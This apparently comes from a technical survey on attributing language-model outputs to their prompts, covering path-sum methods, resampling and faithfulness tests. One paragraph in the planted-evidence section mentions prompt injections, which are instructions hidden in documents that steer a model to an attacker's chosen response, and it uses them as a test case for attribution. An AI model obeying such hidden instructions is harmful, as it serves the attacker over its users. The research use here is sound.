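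In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied AttnLRP, a method that passes credit backward through the network layer by layer, to Qwen3-8B on a task that required finding several facts scattered through a long text. The model's reasoning received about 80% of the answer's credit, rising to over 90% as the reasoning got longer. Even with the model's own tokens left out of the ranking, the share of the needed input tokens that ranked in the top tenth fell from 26% to below 10% with extended reasoning.

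### Summing over paths

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* follows the credit back through the reasoning. Its method, CAGE, works with any attribution method that can explain a single generation step:

1. For every generated token or sentence, compute the influence of everything before it.
2. Set negative influences to zero, and divide the rest by their sum, so that the influences on each generated part add up to 1.
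3. For every path from a part of the prompt to the answer, multiply the influences along the path, then add up the paths.

In an invented example, a prompt has two parts and the model writes one reasoning step before the answer.

| Text being explained | From part 1 | From part 2 | From the reasoning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Answer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Direct credit is a tie, with 0.1 for each part. Adding the path through the reasoning step separates them:

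part 1: 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82

part 2: 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18

For longer responses, let A be the table of all direct influences, written as a matrix. A² then holds the paths with one intermediate stop, A³ those with two, and so on. The sum has a closed form:

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix. The series ends by itself because influence runs only from earlier text to later text. (The paper also prints a formula for a single token that, read literally, stops after one intermediate step. The matrix version covers every path.)

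Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with adding up direct credit, using five underlying methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they padded mathematics problems with copies of the sentence "Unrelated sentence." and counted a real sentence as covered if it got between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. CAGE raised coverage in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and method, including from 0.19 to 0.44 on Qwen3-4B with leave-one-out as the underlying method. Coverage is a good measure only if the model relied about equally on every real sentence, which it may not have done.

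They also used deletion scores (covered in the next section), which are low when removing the highest-ranked text quickly makes the original response improbable. CAGE scored lower in all 120 comparisons, by an average of 11% to 16% depending on the set of tests, though some scores were as close as 0.184 and 0.185.

### What the path sum assumes

The influences on each generated part add up to 1, so every part passes all of its credit back to earlier text. Something in the prompt therefore gets credit even for a step that the model recalled from training, such as "a dozen is 12". The prompt's total credit for a single generated token is always 1, however little the prompt mattered.

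The sum also treats influence as additive and passes it on in fixed proportions. If the reasoning step is "Ana bought 36 eggs in Leeds" and the answer uses only the number, the sentence that mentioned Leeds still gets its share of the step's credit. Tracing credit through tokens instead of sentences reduces this mixing but doesn't remove it, since the model's internal vector for one token also carries information from others.

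Influences that cancel are harder to handle. Suppose a sentence in the prompt contributes equally to two steps, one of which raises the answer's log-probability by 2 nats while the other lowers it by 2. If the signs are kept, the two paths sum to zero, which hides the sentence's influence on both steps. CAGE drops the negative link, so it credits the sentence as if it had only raised the answer's probability.

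Using raw influences in the path sum also causes problems because the links in each path are multiplied. Ten links of 2 give 1,024, and the product of a chain of negative links changes sign with each link. Walker and Ewetz saw both effects when they removed the constraints. In their examples, the values grew so large that the only sentence that seemed important was a generated one they weren't explaining.

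In a test on 100 questions with Qwen3-8B and leave-one-out, the deletion score (lower is better) was 0.186 with both constraints, 0.214 with neither, and 0.246 for direct credit. With a method that combines attention and Integrated Gradients, dropping only the normalization improved the score slightly, from 0.351 to 0.346. So the constraints seem to matter much more for some underlying methods than for others.

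### Following credit in a few hops

CAGE needs an attribution for every generated part, which is slow when a response runs to thousands of tokens. Pan and colleagues' FlashTrace treats the whole reasoning as one target. It first divides the answer's credit among all earlier tokens. It then weights each reasoning token by the credit it received and attributes the weighted reasoning in a single pass. The prompt's final credit is its direct credit plus its second-pass credit multiplied by the share that went to the reasoning. In the example above, this again gives 0.82 and 0.18.

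The results differ when the reasoning has several stages. Pan and colleagues used only one extra pass, or hop, in most of their tests. If that hop redistributes 80% of the total credit and half of that 80% lands on earlier reasoning, 40% of the total never reaches the prompt.

A single pass can handle the whole reasoning because source token j adds the same value vector vⱼ to every target token i, scaled by the attention weight λᵢⱼ. Its contribution to a whole group of targets with weights wᵢ is therefore

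Z = vⱼ × Σᵢ wᵢλᵢⱼ

so the expensive vector needs computing only once. The score is how much smaller the targets' combined vector would be without Z. Pan and colleagues describe this as a measure of how much information gets through, as opposed to a direct causal effect.

FlashTrace took under 20 seconds to trace a 5,000-token response, while the fastest alternative took over 38 minutes. The shortcut loses little accuracy. On MoreHopQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, FlashTrace got a deletion score of 0.128, compared with 0.116 for tracing every reasoning token separately.

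*Tokengeist* (2026) applies the same recursive idea to agents, whose conversations can run for many turns. Without recursion, attribution tends to stop at a recent message from the model instead of reaching the earlier turn where the information came from. Recursion improved the match between recovered and annotated links by 23 to 44 percentage points with two attention-based methods, including AT2.

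Recursion also helped a text-similarity search that doesn't use the model's internals. On one set of conversations, it raised the share of correct sources found from 39.8% to 76.5%. Such a search can't measure what the model relied on, so finding the expected source is not by itself evidence of faithfulness.

### From words back to an image

The problem is worse for models that reason about images, because the reasoning turns visual information into words and the answer then draws on those words. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VTRACE for such models. Like CAGE, it discards negative influences and sums over all paths, but it divides the whole table by its largest entry, so the results are not shares of a fixed total.

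In one example, the evidence was an officer's cap. Direct credit ranked the relevant piece of the image 164th out of 176, the strongest single path ranked it 51st, and all paths together ranked it second. More generally, the image's share of the answer's credit grew with the length of the paths:

| Paths included | Image's share of the answer's credit |
|---|---|
| Direct influence only | 0.7% |
| Up to two links | 1.6% |
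| Up to eight links | 6.2% |
| All | 8.5% |

Counting longer paths automatically gives the image some extra credit, because those paths lead back toward the input. The deletion tests are better evidence that the extra credit is accurate. When image and text were ranked together, the average deletion score was 0.187 with all paths and 0.273 with direct influence only.

VTRACE then adjusts the balance between the image and text scores. It masks the image, the text, and then both, and uses the results to compute a Shapley value for the image and one for the text. If masking the image lowers the log-probability by 3 nats, masking the text lowers it by 5 and masking both lowers it by 6, the image's value is ½ × (3 + 6 − 5) = 2 and the text's is 4. VTRACE would then scale the image scores so that their total is half that of the text scores.

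On six sets of visual reasoning questions with Qwen3-VL-8B, VTRACE's deletion scores were on average 18% lower than the best of seven other methods, including FlashTrace. Yuan and colleagues report that VTRACE can miss image regions that the written reasoning doesn't clearly reflect. Tracing credit through the text may therefore miss information the model used but never wrote down.

### Keeping positive and negative signs

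Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, avoid path sums over the text by scoring the reasoning and the answer together. In the egg example, deleting the sentence about the crates would cost 3.9 nats for the step and 0.01 for the answer, so the prompt's influence is visible again. DeltaTrace divides such a loss among the prompt's tokens:

1. Run the model on the prompt and the finished response.
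2. Run it again with the prompt tokens under study replaced by a token that normally marks the end of a text.
3. For each operation in the network, compute the slope between the two runs, meaning the change in its output divided by the change in its input.
4. Carry the slopes backward from the response's log-probability to the prompt's embeddings, and multiply them by the changes there.

The slope between the two runs reflects a change even if the function has since gone flat, whereas a gradient taken at the flat point would be zero.

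When an operation multiplies two quantities that both change, such as an attention weight p and a value v, DeltaTrace splits the joint effect equally:

change in pv = (average p) × (change in v) + (average v) × (change in p)

Each rule preserves the total, so the attributions add up exactly to the measured change in log-probability. A token can have negative credit if it made the response less likely.

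The whole-response score can also credit parts of the prompt that the answer didn't use. If the model writes a hundred words about some detail of the prompt and then drops it, the detail still gets credit for those words. CAGE and FlashTrace can start from the answer, so they are better suited to finding what it was based on.

Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on the 1,243 examples released with FlashTrace. The table gives some of the deletion scores for Qwen3-8B, where lower is better. FlashTrace builds on Information Flow Routes, which measures only direct credit.

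| Task | Information Flow Routes | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving eight items from a long text | 0.371 | 0.352 | 0.429 |
| Following a chain of ten variable assignments | 0.153 | 0.143 | 0.140 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.354 | 0.349 | 0.232 |
| MoreHopQA | 0.146 | 0.128 | 0.070 |

DeltaTrace had the lowest (best) score of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. On Qwen3.5-9B, which mixes attention with another kind of memory, it beat FlashTrace on 9 of 13. But the test suits DeltaTrace, because both score the full response and replace tokens with the end-of-text token. Finding annotated evidence is a more independent check, and DeltaTrace also beat FlashTrace on that, by 6 to 24 percentage points on the six retrieval tasks with Qwen3-8B.

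FlashTrace's large lead on tasks that involve following variable assignments depended on how the researchers set up the test. Pan and colleagues reported that FlashTrace ranked 51% to 76% of the relevant tokens in the top tenth, while no other method exceeded 25%. In the new tests, Liang and colleagues explained only the answer's tokens and ranked only tokens from the body of the passage. On the two shorter tasks, Information Flow Routes then placed 81% and 70% of the relevant tokens in the top tenth, compared with 72% and 68% for FlashTrace.

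### Rewriting a step

All the methods above keep the model's text as it is, so they can't show what the model would have concluded if it had reasoned differently. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, change the text itself. They cut the reasoning off just before a sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and record the final answers. They do the same with the sentence left in. The sentence's importance is the difference between the two sets of answers, counting only continuations whose replacement sentence has a different meaning:

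importance = KL(answers with a different sentence ‖ answers with the original)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time with the original sentence. The importance is 0.002 nats if the model is right 88% of the time with a different sentence, and 1.03 nats if it is right only 30% of the time.

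Bogdan and colleagues studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten difficult mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect response for each. Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or reconsidered an earlier step had the most influence on the answer, while sentences that performed calculations had less. An older approach, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once, ranked the calculations highest. The two results are compatible because an interrupted model needs the calculation to be already written, while a model that can continue will usually do it anyway.

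One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20. In the thirteenth sentence, it decided to convert the number to decimal, which led it to 419,430 and then to the correct answer of 19. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence, but forcing an immediate answer did not. A path sum starting from "19" might well give most of the credit to the later calculations, since they produced that number.

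Resampling measures a sentence's total effect, including everything it leads the model to write later. To isolate direct effects, Bogdan and colleagues also stopped the model from attending to one sentence at a time and measured how its predictions for each later sentence changed. These direct effects correlated with the resampling results at only 0.20 on average, and at 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some of the disagreement is expected because one method measures total effects and the other measures direct effects, and blocking attention to a sentence also gives the model an unfamiliar input.

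The same approach could measure a prompt's total effect on the answer by deleting a sentence from the prompt, having the model reason afresh many times, and comparing the answers. This would include the prompt's influence on which steps the model writes, but it takes far more computation than rescoring. The responses in the study averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so resampling every sentence of one response 100 times would generate roughly 30 million tokens.

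A low resampling score for a sentence is also ambiguous. The answer may already have been determined before the model wrote the sentence, or the model may have relied on the sentence but been able to reach the same answer another way. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully address the second possibility. This resembles the problem of the two duplicate passages, but here the duplicate is a line of reasoning the model never wrote down.

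## How can an attribution be tested for faithfulness?

For the prompt with three passages, leave-one-out gives all the credit to passage C, while Shapley values rank A and B above C. Choosing between such rankings requires a way to check them against the model.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution is plausible if it looks right to a person, and faithful if it matches what the model relied on. The newsgroup classifier's attributions to "Posting" and "Host" looked absurd, but they were useful because the classifier did rely on those words.

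*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets, measures plausibility and faithfulness separately. To measure plausibility, it compares an attribution with the snippets that human annotators marked as supporting each label. To measure faithfulness, it alters the input and reruns the model.

It is easy to mistake an attribution that looks right to readers for one that is faithful to the model. Huang and Chan show a film review that a model judged negative. Their method, Grad-ELLM, highlights "very little positive", while other methods tend to pick out isolated words such as "positive". Most readers would also choose the whole phrase, but that doesn't show that the model used it.

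Madsen and colleagues split faithfulness into two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement, the only condition most tests measure, means that the attributions predict the effects of ablations within a stated tolerance. Validity means that the model's training covered ablations of that kind.

### Removing the highest-ranked parts

To draw a deletion curve, an analyst removes the parts of the prompt one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the target score after each removal. If the ranking is good, the score falls early. An insertion curve starts from an empty prompt and adds the parts in the same order, so with a good ranking the score should rise early. The deletion scores in the previous section summarize the height of a deletion curve, so lower scores were better.

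Comprehensiveness measures how far the deletion curve falls, averaged over all N removals:

comprehensiveness = (1/N) Σₖ [v(all parts) − v(all but the k highest-ranked)]

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) defines sufficiency by the same formula but removes the lowest-ranked parts first, so a low value is good. Other definitions keep only the highest-ranked parts, and some reverse the sign.

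The top-k log-probability drop, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues used for ContextCite, stops after a fixed number of removals:

top-k drop = log p(R | full prompt) − log p(R | prompt without the k highest-ranked parts)

In the three-passage example, leave-one-out ranks C first and Shapley values rank A and B first. If A comes before B wherever they tie, the results in nats are:

| Test | Better if | Leave-one-out | Shapley values |
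|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 drop | high | 2 | 0 |
| Top-2 drop | high | 2 | 6 |
| Comprehensiveness | high | 3.3 | 4 |
| Sufficiency | low | 4 | 3.3 |
| Average height of the insertion curve | high | 4 | 4.7 |

Leave-one-out performs best on the first test because removing C does at least as much damage as any other single removal. It does not perform best on the other tests because removing A and B together does far more damage than removing C and A.

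The best order for insertion is A, C, B, with an average of 5.3, because B adds nothing once A is present. The same order is the worst for deletion, with a comprehensiveness of 2.7, because B still supplies the fact after A and C are gone. When passages repeat each other, there may be no single ranking that scores well on both tests.

### Predicting the effect of an ablation

The tests above use only the order of the parts. Infidelity, introduced in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), also uses the size of the attributions. It treats them as a prediction of how far the score will fall. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the formula as

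infidelity = E[(φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²]

Here φ is the list of attributions, s is the target score, and I is a random change to the input x. When the change removes whole parts, φ · I is the sum of their attributions, and the term in square brackets is the actual fall in the score. A lower value of the measure is better.

Infidelity depends on how the analyst draws I. If each ablation removes one of the three passages at random, leave-one-out scores 0 and Shapley values score 3.8. If each passage instead has an independent 50% chance of removal, leave-one-out scores 6.5 and Shapley values score 2.3.

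The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, compares predicted and actual effects by rank. Researchers developed it for attributing predictions to training data, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied it to prompts. For each of several random ablations, the analyst adds up the attributions of the parts that remain:

LDS = rank correlation between the sums and the response's actual probabilities

Over all eight ablations of the example, the LDS is 0.80 for Shapley values and 0.52 for leave-one-out. Doubling every attribution would change the infidelity but not the LDS, so a high LDS doesn't mean the attributions are the right size.

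### Matching the test to the question

Nguyen says that all such tests should alter only the parts that were eligible for credit and measure the same target score that the attribution divided up. Suppose an attribution explains "noir" in the translation example, with the preceding French words held fixed. The test should then delete English words and measure the score of "noir". Deleting "Le chien est" or scoring the whole translation would test the answer to a different question.

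A faithfulness test is hard to interpret if it measures a different output from the one the attribution explains. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, studied GPT-2 Small with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activity as many features, most of them inactive at any time. They trained small classifiers to predict a sentence's sentiment from these features and divided each classifier's score among the features. They then changed the features and measured how strongly GPT-2 itself favored "wonderful" over "awful".

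The sizes of the SHAP attributions and these effects had a correlation of only 0.26 for a linear classifier and 0.28 for a nonlinear one. But the attributions explained the classifiers, while the test measured GPT-2. The correlations may be low because the classifiers use the features differently from GPT-2, even if the attributions describe the classifiers well.

### Tests that favor a method

No method can beat leave-one-out on the top-1 drop, because leave-one-out ranks parts by the same quantity that the test measures. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call it an oracle for that test. ContextCite's advantage on the LDS, mentioned earlier, is smaller. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* shows that many existing methods are optimal for infidelity under some particular choice of perturbations, so that choice can determine which method scores best.

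*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) searches for the ranking of parts that scores best. The search tries each part in first place, keeps the most promising candidates, tries every remaining part in second place, and so on. This works for comprehensiveness and sufficiency because both depend only on the order of the parts and add up over the steps. If comprehensiveness fully measured faithfulness, analysts could replace every other attribution method with this search. Anyone who finds the search's output unconvincing as an explanation has to accept that comprehensiveness leaves something out.

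Huang and Chan suggest that Value Zeroing, which blanks out one token at a time, should in theory set the upper bound on scores in deletion tests that measure the change in probability. This is true for the first token removed, but not for the whole curve when tokens duplicate each other, as the leave-one-out results in the table show. In their deletion tests, which counted changed answers, Value Zeroing came first on Llama-3.1-8B and second on Mistral-7B.

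Tuning can also favor a method. For each dataset and model, Huang and Chan chose how many layers Grad-ELLM should combine, using the same measures on which they reported its results. Grad-ELLM's narrow lead on one of the two models could come from this tuning alone.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Deleting single words to produce a deletion curve garbles many of the prompts, so the score may fall because the text is strange rather than because those words mattered. Comparing the curve with curves for random deletion orders helps, because random deletions also garble the text. Nguyen used five random orders for each token when testing Integrated Gradients.

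*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how much these tests depend on unusual inputs. It adds a detector for ablated text, so that the system can respond differently to ablated text while treating intact text as before. On one dataset, this raised the comprehensiveness of random attributions from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's accuracy measure stayed at 58.2. The random attributions were no more informative than before, yet they scored far above the 0.16 that LIME had scored on the unmodified system. Ordinary models have no such detector, but their training may do little to determine how they respond to ablated text.

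*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses a text generator to alter the input while keeping it fluent. The results were consistent across several generators but not across other ways of replacing tokens. Fluent replacements avoid unnatural input, but they also add new meaning that can affect the test.

### Scores from different models

Even a perfect attribution can get different scores on different models. Edin and colleagues show this with linear models of four inputs, where the correct attributions are known. One model gives its inputs weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. With all inputs set to 1, removing them in the correct order gives

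first model: (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.75

second model: (0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.90

The second score is higher only because that model relies on fewer inputs. Interactions between inputs also affect the best possible score, which was 0.6 for a model in which either input of a pair is enough and 0.925 for a similar model that needs both.

The highest achievable comprehensiveness also differs widely between real classifiers. On short Yelp reviews, it averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second.

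The remedy is to rescale each score by the limits for that model and input:

normalized score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

The paper's formula subtracts the highest possible score in the numerator, but its algorithm correctly subtracts the lowest. In the three-passage example, the limits are 2.7 and 4 nats, so Shapley values score 1 and leave-one-out scores 0.5. Finding the exact limits requires trying every order, which means 479 million orders for 12 parts, so Edin and colleagues usually approximate the limits with a search.

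Normalizing often changed which model ranked best but mostly preserved the order of attribution methods within a model. For sufficiency on longer Yelp reviews, the rankings before and after normalization had a correlation of 0.47 for models and 0.97 for methods. Without normalization, it is therefore fairly safe to compare methods on one model, but less safe to claim that one model is easier to explain than another. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that compare unnormalized scores across models.

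### Tests that reward keeping more words

Zhao and Shan evaluated ReAGent with "soft" tests, which use the attributions as probabilities instead of simply removing the top tokens. The sufficiency test keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution, which must lie between 0 and 1, and otherwise replaces its embedding with zeros. The comprehensiveness test removes each token with that probability.

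Both versions measure how far the next-token probabilities move, using the Hellinger distance:

H(p, q) = √[½ × Σᵥ (√p(v) − √q(v))²]

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If H₀ is the distance when every embedding is zero, the two scores are

soft sufficiency = max(0, H₀ − H(after keeping)) / H₀

soft comprehensiveness = H(after removing) / H₀

Higher is better for both. But a method with larger attributions on average keeps more of the text, which by itself tends to raise the sufficiency score. Huang and Chan found a clear case of this on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B:

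| Method | Average number of words kept | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention (last layer) | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores beat Integrated Gradients because they kept more than four times as many words.

The correction that Huang and Chan proposed in January 2026 raises every attribution to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target share π:

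(1/m) × Σ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of tokens and sᵢ is the attribution of token i. For example, attributions of 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01 average 0.25. Taking square roots (α = ½) gives 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.4. The order stays the same, but the test now keeps 40% of the tokens on average instead of 25%. Huang and Chan repeat the test with the share of tokens kept ranging from 5% to 95% and summarize the resulting curve.

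With the correction, every method beat random scores on average sufficiency for both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. On comprehensiveness, however, random scores averaged 0.377 for the larger Llama-3.1-70B, better than Integrated Gradients at 0.366 and two other gradient methods.

Most methods also did better than random scores only when π was above one half, which means keeping more than half of the words in the sufficiency test or removing more than half in the comprehensiveness test. So the sufficiency test offers little evidence that the few words a method ranks highest are better than a random few. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods rank the top words badly or the model needs more context to do the task. If the model can't do the task with most of its input set to zero, the test can't distinguish good attributions from bad ones.

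ReAGent did much worse than in its original evaluation, where Zhao and Shan reported that it was the only method to beat random scores consistently. On the corrected sufficiency test, it scored lower than every other method except random scores on both smaller models. It was close to random on comprehensiveness (0.761 against 0.779 on one model and 0.502 against 0.499 on the other) and on ordinary deletion and insertion tests.

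Huang and Chan's test wasn't fair to ReAGent because, to save computation, they limited it to 32 rounds of replacements, while the original runs took between 108 and 364 on average. ReAGent starts from random scores, so stopping early may leave them nearly random. But the original results aren't reliable evidence of ReAGent's advantage either, because they came from the uncorrected tests.

### Planted evidence

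Another approach is to put text with a known effect in the prompt and check whether the method identifies it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did this with prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document that make the model give an attacker's chosen response. Their method, ContextCite, ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time, both for handwritten attacks and for ones produced by optimization. When such an attack succeeds, the injected text almost certainly caused the response. But this is an easy case because one passage overrides everything else, so success doesn't show that a method can divide credit among several passages that each matter a little.

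Zhao and Shan used a subtler test. In one prompt, a traveler lands in Japan and is "staying in the capital", so the model should continue with "Tokyo". Between the two statements is an irrelevant aside about a dream. They kept only prompts for which the aside didn't change the prediction, and checked whether each method's top tokens included the clue ("Japan") and avoided the aside. These are some of the results for a GPT-2 model with 354 million parameters:

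| Method | Includes the clue | Avoids the aside |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 99% | 50% |
| Attention (all layers) | 94% | 71% |
| ReAGent | 93% | 71% |
| Attention rollout | 36% | 93% |

Attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, avoided the aside most often but usually missed the clue, so both columns are necessary.

Ordinary attention and ReAGent scored almost the same. On the soft tests, however, with the same model and the same kind of prompts, ReAGent scored far above random and attention scored slightly below it. The number of words each method kept could explain some of this gap, but Zhao and Shan did not report those numbers.

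Planted evidence is useful only if it affects the model as intended. Xie and Al-Moubayed deleted the one emotional word from some sentences and added an emotional clause to neutral ones. GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions and 70% of the additions. In the other cases, the answer assumed to be correct did not match the model's behavior. A planted fact also needs to be new to the model, because removing it may change nothing if the model could produce the same output without it.

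The attributions in that study identified the affected features well after additions, with a score of 0.79 where guessing gives 0.5. After deletions, the score was only 0.52. This may be because features that respond to the deleted word are inactive in the remaining sentence, which leaves little activity to attribute.

### Training a model to accept ablations

Steerling-8B was trained on masked text, so each step of a deletion curve made with masks resembles its training data. Madsen and colleagues meet their validity condition in the same way.

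But a mask the model saw in training may affect the output, as it did when Piskorz and colleagues added extra masks to LLaDA. A deletion test that uses masks may also favor Steerling's own attributions, which also use masks as their baseline. And the approach can't test attributions for a model that has already been trained without masks.

### Agreement between methods

Several attribution methods can give similar results without being faithful. In the study by Xie and Al-Moubayed, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed fairly well on the nonlinear classifier, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 between their rankings. However, none of the three had a correlation above 0.28 with the measured effects on GPT-2.

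Agreement between attribution methods doesn't prove that they are faithful, because methods that use the same model and a similar baseline can share errors. For the linear classifier, the three methods are mathematically identical, so their perfect agreement there isn't evidence of faithfulness. Disagreement doesn't prove that a method is wrong either, since leave-one-out and Shapley values can both describe the same model correctly and still rank passages differently.

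### Does any test avoid choosing a baseline?

Tests that remove something need a baseline, just as attributions do. The soft tests use zeros, ContextCite's tests use deletion, and the counterfactual test uses rewritten text. Edin and colleagues used a mask token for most of their models but an end-of-text token for GPT-2, which has no mask token. Even their normalized scores therefore come from slightly different tests.

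If a test uses the same baseline as the attribution, it helps check whether the method did its calculation well, but not whether the baseline was sensible. A different baseline makes the test broader, but a poor result may then only mean that the test and the attribution measured different things.

Testing with planted evidence comes closest to avoiding the choice of baseline, because the original prompt is a natural comparison. But the original prompt is still a baseline, and the test checks only the credit given to the planted text. Attribution defines a part's contribution by comparison with its absence, so any test of that contribution must assume some definition of absence. An analyst can at least repeat a test with several reasonable baselines and put more trust in rankings that do well with all of them.

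## What does a low score mean when the model already knew the answer?

An ablation can remove a passage from the prompt, but it can't remove in-weight knowledge. Suppose a user asks for the moon's diameter and supplies a fact sheet that gives it as 3,475 kilometers. Two models answer correctly, and an analyst rescores the answer with and without the sheet:

| Model | Log-probability with the sheet | Log-probability without it | Attribution of the sheet |
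|---|---|---|---|
| Hasn't learned the fact | −0.1 | −6.0 | 5.9 nats |
| Has learned the fact | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 nats |

The sheet supports the answer equally well in both cases. But for the second model, a page about the tides might also get 0.1 nats, and the analyst couldn't tell from the attributions whether the sheet or the page supports the answer.

The learned fact acts like a second copy of the passage that the analyst can't delete. Shapley values split the credit between two copies in a prompt, but they don't help here because every order starts from a model that already has the fact. The sheet always comes second and gets 0.1 nats.

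### Teaching a model the facts first

Trinh and colleagues studied this effect in July 2026 by controlling what models knew. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on cybersecurity texts. Without any passages to read, Llama's accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 42.2% to 76.6%, and Qwen3-8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%.

The dataset has 1,987 cybersecurity questions, each with six passages. Three come from the fine-tuning texts and three from a related collection not used in fine-tuning. GPT-4o picked the most relevant passages and joined them into one document.

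The study tested ContextCite, TokenShapley, AttriBoT and TracLLM. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out. TracLLM repeatedly splits the context in half and keeps the highest-scoring pieces. It scores each piece by the larger of twice its leave-one-out effect and its effect when it is the only context, so duplicates can still get credit.

Trinh and colleagues ranked the passages with each method before and after fine-tuning, and measured how well the two rankings agreed:

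agreement = Σ_d (½)^d × (share of the top d passages that both rankings include)

Half of the weight therefore falls on whether the top passage is the same.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Identical rankings score 1, but two random orders of six passages would average 0.31 to 0.33, depending on how the formula treats ranks beyond the sixth. The lowest scores are therefore barely better than chance.

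Scores generally fell after fine-tuning for the three methods that use the response's probability. TokenShapley compares hidden states instead, and its scores changed only slightly.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that attribution rankings depend on the model's knowledge as well as on the context. That seems right, but the study doesn't show how much of the change in rankings comes from knowledge. Fine-tuning on unrelated texts might also change the rankings, and so might rerunning ContextCite with new random ablations. Once a model can answer without any of the passages, their scores are all close to zero and their order may be mostly noise.

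### Telling learned passages from new ones

In a second test, Trinh and colleagues checked whether attributions could show which passages came from the fine-tuning texts. The four methods return only scores, so the researchers added rules that turn scores into labels. With AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a passage counted as new to the model if it had at least one sixth of the positive credit. The rule for ContextCite and TracLLM also accounted for how well the model could answer without any passages.

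Guessing would get half of the labels right, and the best result was 52%, for TokenShapley on Llama. On the two smaller models, no other cutoff separated the two kinds of passage either, so the rules weren't the only problem.

However, the test gave removal-based methods little effect to measure. It used only questions that the original model got wrong and the fine-tuned model answered correctly without any of the six passages, so the new passages were about as redundant for the fine-tuned model as the learned ones.

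The rules also magnify tiny differences. If the six passages score 0.05, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0 nats, the first two get the label "new", although none of the six had any real effect.

### Likelihood or correct answers

Trinh and colleagues also question the usual faithfulness tests. The top-k drop and the LDS both remove text and measure the response's probability, so they have the same weakness as the methods they evaluate. Trinh and colleagues instead propose a test based on the accuracy of the original, untuned model. It measures how much of the accuracy gained from the full context remains when the model is given only the top-ranked passages, and how much is lost when those passages are removed.

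For Qwen3-32B, the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest preserved the whole gain. Removing them lost only 44% of it, presumably because the other three contained some of the same information. The task score is the geometric mean of the two shares, √(1.00 × 0.44), or 0.66. Trinh and colleagues then take the harmonic mean of this score and the before-and-after agreement.

This combined score ranks the methods very differently from the likelihood-based tests. These are some of the results for Qwen3-8B:

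| Method | Top-1 drop (HotpotQA) | LDS (HotpotQA) | Combined score (cybersecurity, top three passages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttriBoT | 92.2 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| TracLLM | 88.7 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| ContextCite | 45.2 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| TokenShapley | 3.5 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

TokenShapley goes from last place to first, but the likelihood-based tests used Wikipedia questions and news articles, while the combined score used the cybersecurity questions. The reversal could therefore come from the material instead of the measure. Running both kinds of test on the same questions would help settle this.

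Some of the numbers may also be unreliable. On Llama, both shares are multiples of one eighth for three of the four methods, which suggests a small sample or heavily rounded accuracies. On one dataset, also with Llama, ContextCite beat AttriBoT on the top-1 drop by 64.2 to 38.9, even though AttriBoT approximates exact leave-one-out, which no method can beat on that test. The approximations may explain part of the gap, but it is large enough to suggest an uneven comparison.

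### Did the methods fail?

Trinh and colleagues treat the low scores as a failure. They think a passage should score high if its information contributes to a correct answer, even if the model already has that information in its weights. They warn that a system that discards low-scoring passages may throw away evidence needed to verify the answer.

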